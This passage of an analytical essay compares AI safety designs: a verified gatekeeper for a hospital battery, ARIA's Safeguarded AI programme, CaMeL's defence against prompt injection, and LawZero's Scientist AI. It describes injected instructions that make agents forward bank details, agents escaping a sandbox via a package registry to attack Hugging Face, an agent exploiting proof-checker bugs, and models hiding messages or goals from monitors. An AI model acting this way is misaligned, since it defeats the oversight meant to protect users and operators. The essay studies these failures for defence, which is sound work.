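To see how the parts fit together, suppose a hospital has a 10 MWh battery connected to the power grid. An AI controller decides every five minutes whether to buy or sell electricity, and the specification requires the battery to always hold at least 2 MWh for emergencies.

Engineers put a small program, called a gatekeeper, between the AI and the battery, and add a simple backup controller that stops any discharge and slowly recharges the battery. This design, known as a black-box simplex architecture, doesn't require proving anything about the AI. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper who now directs ARIA's programme, recommends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

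In the world model, the battery can't lose more than 1 MWh in five minutes, the meter is accurate to within 0.1 MWh, and the backup takes no more than five minutes to stop a discharge. The gatekeeper then needs only one rule: the AI may control the battery while the meter reads at least 4.1 MWh, and the backup takes over below that.

In the worst case, the meter reads 4.1 when the battery holds 4.0. The AI sells as fast as it can, and five minutes later the battery holds 3.0. The gatekeeper calls the backup, which takes the full five minutes to act, and the charge stops falling at 2.0. No sequence of commands from the AI can drain the battery further, so the engineers can prove that the specification holds for any AI, including one that is trying to drain it.

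The guarantee becomes probabilistic if the switch to the backup can stick. Suppose that, under the world model, the switch sticks at most once in 10 million uses, and the gatekeeper retires the AI after 1,000 uses in a year. The probability of a violation is then at most 1,000 in 10 million, so ε is one in 10,000 per year.

The engineers have proved that the arithmetic is right. If they verify the gatekeeper as thoroughly as NICTA's researchers verified seL4, they will also have proved that its code follows the rule. They have assumed the three claims about the battery, the failure rate of the switch, and hardware that runs the code correctly. They have also assumed that the gatekeeper is the only route to the battery, so the proof doesn't cover a hacker who reaches it another way. The hospital may also need more than 2 MWh, in which case the system would meet its specification and still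 leave the hospital short of electricity.

A monitor can catch some of these errors while the system runs. If the charge fell by 1.3 MWh in five minutes, the world model would clearly be wrong, and the monitor could switch to the backup immediately. That might still be too late, because the engineers calculated the safety margin from the same wrong model.

The proof has a practical advantage over seL4's, which the developers must repair whenever they change the kernel. The hospital could install a new AI every week without changing the proof, because nothing in it refers to the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to reduce the safety tax. Developers have to repeat thorough testing for every new AI system, but they could reuse a good world model and specification many times. The system still loses some performance, because the AI always has to stop with at least 3 MWh in the battery and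 so gives up at least 1 MWh that it could have sold. A better meter or a faster backup would reduce that loss.

### What the developer of a general agent would need

Engineers could build most of the battery system today. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that writing safety specifications is already routine in automated control, where engineers prove, for example, that a robot avoids collisions.

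A company that sells a general-purpose agent would need far more. If the agent answers a firm's customers, changes their orders and issues refunds, its world model would have to cover what customers might do after reading its messages. The 2024 paper suggests describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for each one, but the set would be enormous. The company would also need a formal definition of harm to a customer, a verifier fast enough to check each action, and a backup that could safely take over halfway through a dispute. Users often give general agents new kinds of tasks, and the company would have to redo some of this work for each new kind.

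The tools are incomplete even for engineered systems. ARIA is still paying researchers to develop a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes and neural networks. Other teams are working on ways for many AI agents to store and check proofs together, and for people to inspect the resulting specifications.

In her reply to critics, Ammann accepts that the approach best suits areas that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, but she argues that developers could still cover many uses by building many narrow applications with the same tools. This is a reasonable answer for a power grid operator, but it leaves out chat and general agents, which are most of what the leading AI developers sell.

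Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing software, and likes formal verification. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he thinks verified software would be "uncompetitive" as a replacement for general AI, because machine learning does some jobs better than any program people could write explicitly. The battery design avoids part of this objection because it keeps the AI behind the gatekeeper. The objection still applies fully where nobody can write the gatekeeper's world model.

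### Proofs about a model and events in the world

Critics of the framework mostly object to the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on a Mars mission, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

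He also objects that supporters promise proofs of zero failures when engineers can offer only estimates. Martinez Suñe replied that the framework requires a quantified level of risk, not a failure rate of 0%. The formula above supports this reply. But if the world model is wrong, a limit of one in 10,000 is no more trustworthy than a limit of zero.

The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about machines that make DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues list, as a possible application, an AI that would verify for each requested sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body. He cites a leading 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes of simulated time for one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection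 to a separate paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dalrymple. He reads their proposal as requiring the machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, which he says asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Ammann answers that the checker only has to show that the virus cannot enter human cells, not predict the illness. It would compare each viral protein with each protein on the cells' surface and pass the sequence if no pair could let the virus in. This is an example of what she calls a sound overapproximation, a model that allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts.

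Her check would be much easier than simulating a body, but it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson had already mentioned another, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had proposed something simpler still, a machine that would make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board had approved. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine obeys such a list. The proof would not involve any biology, though, and public safety would depend on the board's judgement and on nobody tampering with the machine.

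An overapproximation can also be too cautious to be useful. If the hospital's engineers had to assume that the meter could be wrong by 8 MWh, the gatekeeper would never let the AI sell anything. Another commenter on Ammann's reply, who had attended the workshop where work on the 2024 paper began, dismissed useful overapproximations as infeasible and called the whole approach "vaporware". He also claimed, wrongly, that nobody with a real guarantee would need a monitor. The guarantee holds only while the world model is valid, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't. His demand for a working demonstration is fair. Someone else replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA's projects should provide the test.

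Dickson is probably right about the threats that most worry AI safety researchers, since nearly all of them involve people reacting to what an AI does. Ammann's argument is stronger for equipment that people designed, because engineers can choose a machine that is easy to model, fit a better meter or widen a safety margin, and they don't need to know everything about the starting conditions.

### Putting harm into a specification

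The hospital's specification was a single number. A developer who wanted to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would find the specification harder to write, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and how, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a capable AI might then keep complaints down by hiding its mistakes, so a stronger AI needs a more accurate specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

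Supporters reply that a specification can list states the system must not enter, without defining everything people value. The hospital's engineers used this approach to avoid having to define a good electricity trade. They can also require the gatekeeper to keep the system in states from which the backup can recover it, which is often easier to check than safety itself. Other AI systems could look for cases where a draft specification gives unexpected results. Regulators and the public can also debate a written specification, whereas they cannot read the values a developer has trained into a neural network.

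These replies help most when a system does one job, but they don't define harm for a system that does any job its user thinks of. Most other approaches to AI safety also need some account of what the AI should and shouldn't do, as Ammann points out, so this difficulty is not a reason to prefer them. But guaranteed safe AI requires that account in a formal language before the product ships, whereas a developer that uses ordinary training and testing can release its product with a vague one.

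A very capable AI might also satisfy the specification but still do harm by hiding a manipulative message in its output. To prevent this, Ammann would require a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, which leaves no room for a hidden message. This works for a calculation with a single result, but a report or computer program has many acceptable versions. For those, she would relax the rule and limit how much information the AI's choice of version could carry. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work the strict rule would allow, which may matter more to an AI company than whether the proof is possible.

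### What no checker can do

Some critics make the more basic objection that no checker can recognise every safe program. This follows from results that Alan Turing and others proved decades ago. Three papers from 2026 apply those results to AI.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each one may run. The only rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. One program searches for an even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's long-standing conjecture is that no such number exists. The program obeys the rule exactly when the conjecture is true, so certifying the program would mean settling the conjecture. Watching the program run doesn't help, because it may open the safe at the next step. Pérez-Acle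 proves that every gatekeeper that demands checkable evidence and makes no mistakes will fail to certify some safe programs.

A time limit makes the question answerable, but answering it can take a lot of computation. If the rule covers only a program's first million steps, the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for a million steps and see whether it breaks the rule. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can be right about every program and always be much faster than that. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes before the time limit, its prediction about that program will be wrong.

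Such programs are rare unless somebody sets out to write them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% opened the safe. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest length generated. A test of 128 steps missed none. This is reassuring about accidents, but an AI trying to deceive its gatekeeper would not write programs at random.

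Under the theorem, a gatekeeper can still reject whatever it can't prove safe, as the hospital's gatekeeper rejects some harmless trades. Linux already does this when users load small extension programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel. A checker admits only those it can prove safe, and programmers rewrite the others until they pass. Rust's compiler also rejects some correct code, but Google adopted the language anyway. The limit therefore makes a gatekeeper less useful but not unsafe, and developers will care how much useful work it rejects.

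Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, agree that the old theorems don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. The usual method is to find a property that holds at the start and after every step, and that rules out the forbidden event, as the hospital's engineers did with their charge levels. Kang and Kim advise engineers to design a system together with its proof, because it may be impossible to find a proof for a system that already exists.

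They then name four risks that remain once a proof exists. The program that checks the proof may have a bug. The mathematical theory behind the proof may contain a contradiction. The formal definition of safety may not match what people mean by the word. And the real system may differ from the one in the proof.

Two of these have already caused problems. Lean, a widely used proof checker, had several bugs that let it accept invalid proofs. OpenAI's models helped find them, and an OpenAI agent used one to prove a false statement in two ways. Lean's developers have fixed the known bugs, but a gatekeeper that relies on a proof checker has to assume that no others remain, and the AI it guards against may be good at finding them.

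The fourth risk resembles what went wrong in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents in an isolated environment. Kang and Kim recount that the agents escaped through a package registry, a service for downloading software, which was the only part of the environment that could reach parts of the internet. Roughly 700 agents then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment but had not proved it secure. A proof would have helped only if its model of the environment had included the registry and its flaws. The hospital's engineers similarly assumed that the gatekeeper was the only route to the battery.

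A third paper, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), claims more than it shows. It concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour once the behaviour is complex enough, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that could produce a record of the behaviour. But the theorem is about proving both that a behaviour complies with the policy and that it is highly complex. Mathematicians already knew that high complexity is unprovable beyond a certain point, and a verifier only needs to prove compliance. For example, if the policy is that a car must stay below 50 km/h, a verifier can confirm compliance from the speeds in a log, however complex the log is.

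### ARIA's change of course

ARIA published the first plan for its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers.

The work had three parts. Some teams would build the mathematical tools. One non-profit would receive £18 million to train AI systems that could use those tools to build models and proofs. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as balancing energy networks and planning clinical trials.

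In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million part shortly before applications for its main phase closed, and it moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

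It then dropped a planned funding round for physical applications as well. That work would have shown customers a safer way to use powerful AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

Ammann's revised plan, published in May 2026, gives up on the original route to adoption. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international consensus on using gatekeepers "has become less likely", and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient, mainly by proving that important software is secure, with AI doing much of the work. ARIA's model for this is HACMS, the American project that put seL4 in a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

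By May, ARIA had allocated all the money for tools, and it opened a call for cybersecurity projects that closed in July. It has not yet announced the winners, but it now accepts further proposals year-round. ARIA wants teams to build software components ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each result. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send over the internet what they once sent over private wires. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way.

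Some earlier work on physical systems continues. A team led by the start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. Ammann still lists a controller with a monitor and a verified backup, like the hospital's, as a possible application, but cybersecurity comes first.

ARIA's two reasons for changing course have different implications for adoption. The cancelled training project doesn't count against the framework, because ARIA dropped it when AI companies began to supply the same abilities without public money. If those abilities make proofs cheap to produce, more developers may be willing to use them. The second reason is a worse sign. The original plan relied on an agreement that would bind every developer, because a gatekeeper costs money and limits what a product can do, and the programme's leaders no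 longer expect such an agreement soon. Gatekeepers at careful companies also do little good if anyone can download an equally dangerous model without one.

The programme now proves properties of AI-written software, which is useful but much less ambitious than proving that an AI system's actions are safe. A firewall's world model, for example, needs to describe only the messages that can arrive and what an attacker can do. ARIA has moved towards the kind of problem that formal methods have handled before, much as CHERI's supporters turned from phones to microcontrollers.

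AI developers may still want ARIA's tools to make their models more capable. Dalrymple said that leading AI companies were eager for difficult new tasks on which to train their models, and a proof checker can mark answers more reliably than a set of tests can. If companies adopted the tools for this reason, any gain in safety would be a side effect. Similarly, Google was interested in memory tagging because it helped engineers find bugs.

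### CaMeL: a narrower guarantee for existing models

Developers can already get a smaller guarantee without modelling the outside world or replacing their AI models. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and collaborators introduced in 2025, protects agents from prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or email, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user.

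Suppose a user asks an agent to send the March invoice to the firm's accountant, whose address is in a shared file. An attacker has added a line to the file telling any AI that reads it to forward the firm's bank details to another address. An ordinary agent may follow that instruction. Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, but *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that such training gives no formal guarantee and that attackers can adapt to it.

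CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to find the accountant's address, find the invoice, and send the invoice to that address. The second reads the shared file and picks out the address, but it has no tools, so it can't send anything. The attacker's line may corrupt the second model's output, but it can't add a step to the program.

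The attacker could still trick the second model into returning the wrong address. CaMeL deals with this through an interpreter, the software that runs the program step by step. The interpreter labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may see it, and checks the labels against a security policy before each use of a tool. If the policy forbids sending invoices to an address from a file that outsiders can edit, the interpreter stops the email.

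CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, though they differ somewhat from CHERI's. A program must hold a CHERI capability to reach memory, while CaMeL's capabilities travel with the data and restrict where it may go. In both systems, a simple mechanism enforces the limits even if an attacker has fooled the more complicated part.

The first tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while attackers plant instructions in their data. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) reports that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The protected agent therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks.

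Researchers have since turned to groups of agents that pass work to one another, where an instruction hidden in one agent's database can reach another agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) starts from CaMeL to defend such groups because it was much more secure on AgentDojo than several defences that use fewer resources, including one that restricts which tools the agent can use. The paper also predicts that CaMeL will reduce performance less as models get better at planning and writing code, which is plausible because the first model has to write its program before any model has read the data.

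The same feature makes some requests awkward. If a user tells an agent to do whatever the latest email from the boss asks, the instructions are in the data, and CaMeL is designed to stop the agent from obeying data. The guarantee is also only as good as the policy, which somebody has to write for each tool. A strict policy means more requests for the user's permission, and people who see too many tend to approve them without reading. CaMeL also doesn't check whether information is true, so an attacker who can edit a sales report could make the agent give its user a false summary without breaking any rule about where data may go.

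In the terms of Dalrymple and colleagues, CaMeL has a very small world model, which covers the agent's tools and the data that moves between them. Its specification is a list of forbidden transfers, which the interpreter enforces while the agent runs. A developer can put all of this around a model it already sells. Developers also have a commercial reason to do so, which they lack for most of guaranteed safe AI, because businesses will hesitate to give an agent their email and bank details if a stranger's web page can take control of it.

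## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

People write the rules for the hospital's gatekeeper and for CaMeL by hand. Neither could judge whether an unfamiliar action by a general agent is likely to hurt someone. Scientist AI is meant to make that judgement by learning how the world works from data. It would estimate the probability of harm rather than prove that an action is safe, and its designers argue that people could trust the estimate because nothing in training would reward the system for misleading them.

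Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), four months before Bengio launched LawZero. They think an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act in the world. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it can do very little because it only outputs probabilities. Removing either goals or the ability to act should be enough to prevent the danger, but the designers restrict both in case one safeguard partly fails.

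Bengio's team objects to the way companies train AI now. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, which is full of people's aims, including self-preservation and deception. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, such as giving answers that people like. The team worries that both steps can give a system goals that nobody chose. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a three-stage replacement for this training and try to prove that it is unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

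### Separating claims from facts

In the first stage, software rewrites the training text so that each record is either a fact or a claim by somebody. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For instance, the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The software records only that the website made this claim. It treats text that claims nothing the same way, so "Hello!" becomes a record that someone said hello.

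An ordinary language model learns to predict the text of a flat-earth website, while Scientist AI has to explain why someone wrote it. For every claim X, training makes the system treat "X is true" as one possible explanation, alongside others, such as the writer being mistaken.

Suppose a company's brochure says that its new drug prevents migraines, and the system starts with a 10% probability that this is true. If the company would print the claim 90% of the time for a drug that works and 60% of the time for one that doesn't, Bayes' rule raises the probability to only 14%. An independent trial then reports a benefit. If such trials report a benefit for 80% of drugs that work and 5% of those that don't, the probability rises to 73%. A user could then ask whether the drug works, rather than what a brochure or a doctor would say about it.

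However, most writing outside mathematics and experimental science consists of claims, so the system would see few plain facts about subjects such as people's intentions. It might learn to treat "X is true" to mean "an expert would say X", and so go back to imitating people. Bengio and colleagues reply that a real fact helps explain many records at once, including measurements, translations and conflicting testimony, so the simplest explanation of the data should use the intended meaning. They present this as an assumption to test experimentally, for example by asking the same question in different words and languages, and the rest of the design depends heavily on it.

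### Estimating probabilities

In the second stage, developers train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement after taking all the data into account:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

Here Q is the Predictor's answer, y is the statement in question, x is the context the user supplies, and D is the rewritten dataset. P₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. It favours simple theories by halving a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down, so ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less likely. The designers expect this to count against any theory that contains a hidden agenda, because the agenda would make the theory longer without helping it explain the data.

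A posterior also averages over every plausible theory instead of choosing one. Suppose a theory with 95% probability implies that an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and a rival theory with 5% probability implies a 30% chance. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 0.1%. The posterior weights the two estimates by probability and gives about 1.6%, which is a much better basis for deciding whether to allow the action.

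A second network, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that might help answer a hard question. For the migraine drug, one such statement might be that the company hid some failed trials. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are and averages its answer over several sets of them. People can read the statements to see what the answer was based on.

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for questions about the whole world, so the network has to approximate it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that their preferred methods had been tried only on theories within particular fields, using networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. They expect accuracy to improve with more computing power, because developers can generate extra training examples from the system's own theories.

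### Training that ignores consequences

A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world. Suppose investors ask how likely a bank is to fail this month. If the system publishes 20%, most depositors stay and the risk is 20%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the risk rises to 99%. Each forecast is correct once published, but the second leaves much less uncertainty about what will happen. A developer who rewarded the system for how accurate its forecasts turned out to be could therefore train it to publish forecasts that cause banks to fail.

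LawZero's answer is consequence-invariance, which means that training must never reward or select a version of the Predictor because of what happens when people receive its answers. Training may use only the prior and a fixed set of past data. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also stops a developer from trying several versions with the public and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best.

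The Predictor can still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. Someone could ask what would happen to the bank if the system published a forecast of 99%. If the bank later failed, developers could add that to the data for a future version, but they could not use it to score the earlier forecast. Separate code, not the neural network, would choose between the two self-fulfilling forecasts. People would still have to set the criteria for that choice, such as preferring the less harmful forecast, but the criteria would be written down for others to inspect.

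The mathematical definition swaps future outcomes that are equally likely under the prior. If the swap would change how training treats a Predictor, training is favouring one outcome over another. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that randomly goes up or down by one, where each published forecast affects the odds. A Predictor that passes the test cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it must treat 5 and −5 as mirror images. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the property doesn't rule out every kind of steering. Bengio and colleagues also say the property is hard to check from a system's behaviour. A customer would probably have to inspect the training process or trust the developer.

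### When the guardrail withholds an answer

In the third stage, ordinary code, which the designers call a scaffold, sends questions to the Predictor and decides what to release. Before releasing an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the system stays silent. The guardrail compares the two in log-odds:

increase = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

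Here p₁ is the probability of harm after answering and p₀ is the probability after withholding the answer. If the increase from p₀ to p₁ reaches a chosen threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer.

Suppose someone asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and the specified harm is a serious poisoning. The Predictor estimates a 0.1% chance of harm if the system stays silent, since the person may experiment anyway, and a 1% chance if it answers. The log-odds are −6.91 for silence and −4.60 for answering, an increase of about 2.3. If the threshold is 1, the guardrail withholds the answer. An answer could then raise the odds of harm by a factor of at most about 2.7, so the guardrail would release one here only if the chance of harm stayed below roughly 0.27%.

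Because the rule measures relative increases, it can be too lenient when the risk is already high. An answer that raised the chance of harm from 20% to 40% would increase the log-odds by only 0.98, so the same guardrail would release it. The guardrail in the 2025 proposal instead withheld an answer when the probability of harm itself was too high. A cautious developer would probably want both rules.

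Small increases can also build up. Ten answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.5 would all pass, but if their effects added up, they would raise a 0.1% chance of harm to about 13%. The 2026 paper sets a separate limit on the whole system's total risk, but leaves it to future work to show how limiting each answer would keep the total within that limit. The rule also assumes that staying silent is the safe choice, which could be wrong if, for example, a doctor needed an urgent answer.

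### A theorem about dangerous Predictors

A Predictor could make its own guardrail fail by underestimating harm. The main safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that underestimates harm so badly that using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than the system-wide limit. The theorem is aimed at harms that need many coordinated errors, such as a system gradually escaping human oversight while every step passes the guardrail.

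To state the theorem, the authors sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training error, meaning how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

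If one in a trillion random Predictors were dangerous in the worst band, and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof is only a few lines long, but showing that C and R are small is hard, and according to the paper, nobody can compute either directly in practice. The theorem requires only that C be finite, so C × R could exceed 1, in which case the bound would give a developer no information.

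The paper illustrates why R might be tiny with a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper describes this figure as illustrative and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

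But that reassuring number depends almost entirely on assuming that errors are independent, and a neural network's errors are often related. A Predictor that underestimated the danger of flattering vulnerable people could make the same error in all 10,000 messages. The share of dangerous Predictors might then be close to 1%. According to an appendix to the paper, the estimate can break down if harmful errors follow patterns that are common among Predictors with similar training error. The argument is stronger for plots that require many different errors in combination, such as hiding a theft from an accountant, a security team and a bank.

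C is plausibly small, because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors and so could favour them only by accident. But such accidents are hard to rule out. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors with similar training error, and finding many would show that R is not small. Random networks almost never predict well, though, so sampling them gives hardly any evidence about the low-error bands where a useful product would be, and finding no dangerous Predictors would prove little.

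A simpler result does not depend on the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the true posterior, and if a guardrail based on the true posterior would be safe, the Predictor's guardrail approaches the same safety. But this does not establish how safe the system is before then, when a developer would be selling it.

### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only the danger that the Predictor itself behaves as if it had hidden goals, not the danger that people use an honest Predictor to do harm. Someone could ask it how to make a weapon. They could also turn the whole arrangement into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out the action and reporting the result. The designers would use the guardrail against such requests, but they also call for laws and international agreements.

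The theorem also doesn't cover unintentional errors. It measures danger using the posterior, which can be wrong if the data contain too little about a hazard. Guaranteed safe AI has the same problem if its world model is wrong. A company that buys a guardrail will care whether the guardrail misses dangerous actions, whatever the reason.

The paper also does not cover the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor, of several Predictors interacting, or of systems whose training data someone has manipulated. People must still decide which harms the guardrail should check for. Perhaps most importantly for a developer, the paper lists requirements for the software that rewrites the training text but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. That software would have to distinguish a measurement from a claim about a measurement across an enormous amount of text, and its errors would enter the training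 data as facts.

### Could the Predictor acquire goals anyway?

A network might develop a goal as a side effect of learning to predict well. It could then answer most questions accurately but give false answers where they helped it reach the goal. The designers reply that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. False answers would also increase its training error, and training would not reward it for achieving the goal. If the false answers depended on reasoning that the Explainer put into words, people could find that reasoning in the explanations.

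This last reply doesn't cover reasoning that never appears in words. Getting a system to report what it has worked out internally, instead of an answer that merely looks right to people, is a general problem that AI researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves this problem. For any hidden reasoning that remains, they rely on the theorem's assumption that coordinated deception is rare, so their reply won't reassure critics who doubt that assumption.

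A low average training error doesn't rule out serious errors about harm either. If one training question in 1,000 concerned a serious danger, a Predictor could get all of those questions wrong and still do well on average. The design therefore requires safety questions to have substantial weight in training. Developers could do this for harms they had thought of, but it would be harder to make sure the questions covered unforeseen ones.

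### Do accuracy and safety support each other?

LawZero says in a statement published with its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". If this were true in the sense that matters to developers, Scientist AI would have no safety tax, and competition would be much less of an obstacle to adoption.

The claim is reasonable as a description of the training target. A Predictor that hides a danger is making an error, so training that reduces its errors should also make it safer. In most current systems, training can increase reward without improving safety, because an answer that pleases the user may be rewarded even if it is false.

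Companies would also want to know whether Scientist AI predicts as well as a language model that costs the same to train, and nobody has tested this. Its designers argue that rewriting the text adds information without removing any, so a good Predictor should in principle be able to do what a language model does. They describe this as an engineering requirement they have not verified.

Even a very accurate Predictor could be less useful than an agent. Customers pay for agents that finish work, and a company can train a coding agent by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of tests. The Predictor could learn to estimate whether a program would pass, and separate code could generate many programs and pick the one it rates most likely to pass. Bengio and colleagues expect to add tools and actions in this way, through code that people can inspect. It is unclear whether the result could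 compete with an agent that learned directly from success and failure, and adoption depends heavily on the answer.

The guardrail's mistakes would also disrupt the agent's work. If an agent took 200 steps to complete a task and the guardrail wrongly blocked 1% of harmless steps, it would interrupt about 87% of tasks at least once. The developer could reduce interruptions by raising the threshold for blocking, but the guardrail would then let more harmful actions through. A more accurate Predictor would improve this tradeoff without removing it. Greater accuracy can also conflict with safety, because it would make the system more helpful to someone planning an attack.

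### What a developer would have to replace

A company that adopted the full design could keep its chips, its general type of neural network and its original collection of text. It would have to change most of the steps between the text and the product:

| Part of the work | Usual practice | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Train on text much as people wrote it | Rewrite it as facts and attributed claims |
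| Starting point | Build on an existing language model | Train a new network from scratch |
| First training goal | Predict the next word | Estimate how probable statements are |
| Later training | Reward popular answers and successful actions | No rewards for effects on people or the world |
| Choosing a version | Any useful measure, including users' reactions | No measure based on the effects of its answers |
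| Product | A system that writes and acts | A system that gives probabilities, with separate code for everything else |

The company would give up methods that work for ones that nobody has demonstrated at scale. It also couldn't easily introduce the design piece by piece, the way Google introduced Rust. If it rewrote its text but kept rewarding the Predictor for pleasing users, it would lose consequence-invariance, which is the main reason to expect honest answers.

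### A guardrail for existing agents

LawZero plans to enter the market with a guardrail for other companies' agents, which would not require those companies to do any of this. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples of systems the guardrail would monitor. Their developers could keep their models, training methods and customers, much as a software company could add stack canaries without rewriting its programs.

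The 2025 proposal included a quick way to build such a guardrail. Developers would take one of the most capable existing models and train it further to generate possible explanations and estimate the risk of harm, which would be far cheaper than starting again. However, that model would already have learned to imitate people and perhaps to please them, which are the problems Scientist AI is meant to avoid. The Predictor in the 2026 paper does not start from an existing language model. The version easiest to adopt therefore has much weaker theoretical support, and it is unclear which version LawZero will release first.

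Bengio and colleagues also wrote that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the AI may find ways around it. This could be the plan's most expensive requirement. LawZero would have to keep up with companies that have much larger budgets and release better models every few months. If it adapted one of their models instead, it would depend on that company for access. Running the guardrail would cost money too, because it has to estimate the risks of allowing and blocking each action, and may need to average over several explanations each time.

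There is little experimental evidence on Scientist AI so far. The 2026 paper proposes tests but reports no experiments, and LawZero does not appear to have published a test of the Predictor. LawZero's *Research* page does describe an experiment on existing language models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. Its researchers altered the models' internal activity during the processing of a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence had been affected. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes make similar alterations during training, so a model might be able to tell training from ordinary use and behave differently in each. This is a reason to worry about current models, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI would be safer.

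A useful early test would be to train an existing model further with LawZero's method and compare it with an ordinary monitor built from the same model. The authors suggest a similar experiment. The test could show whether the method catches more harmful actions for the same number of false alarms. AI companies would probably find such a result more persuasive than the theorem.

### Money and customers

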